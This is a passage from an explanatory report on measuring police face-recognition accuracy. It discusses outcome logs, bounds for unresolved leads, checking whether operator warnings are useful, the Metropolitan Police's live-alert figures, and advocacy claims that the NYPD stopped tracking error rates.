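If the log recorded outcomes, an agency could calculate the share of leads that were correct for each kind of input. Some cases will never be resolved, and the agency should report how much these could change the result. Suppose that of 100 leads from doorbell cameras, 40 prove correct, 20 prove wrong and 40 remain unknown. The share correct among resolved cases is 67%, but the true share could be from 40% to 80%. An arrest should not count as confirmation, because it may have been based on the match itself.

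An agency could also use the log to check whether a warning is useful. If leads from searches that operators ran despite a warning are correct as often as other leads, the warning isn't identifying bad inputs. A hard stop prevents the agency from collecting this evidence because the blocked searches never run. To collect some, the agency could later run some blocked searches from solved cases, without giving the results to investigators.

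*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports that hospital administrators judged an alert's success by whether it worked as designed and gave accurate information, not by whether clinicians accepted it or patients benefited.

Live face recognition uses cameras to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Its outcomes are easier to collect because officers can often check someone's identity on the spot. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were correct. This figure does not count wanted people who walked past without an alert. It also does not apply to searches with old CCTV stills, which use different pictures and rarely allow an immediate identity check.

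Amnesty International's *USA* claims that the New York police stopped tracking the accuracy of face recognition in 2015 after finding that the error rate was too high. Siffert, writing in *Amnesty Newsletter* for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York campaign group, makes the same claim. The two accounts are not independent, because both draw on more than 2,700 police records that the groups obtained through a lawsuit.

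Neither account gives the error rate, explains how the police calculated it or includes a reply from the department. Both groups want to ban the technology. If their accounts are right and the department did not resume tracking errors, it had no regular measure of accuracy in 2017, when its detectives searched with Harrelson's portrait, or around 2018, when its training material described pasting in other people's lips and eyes.
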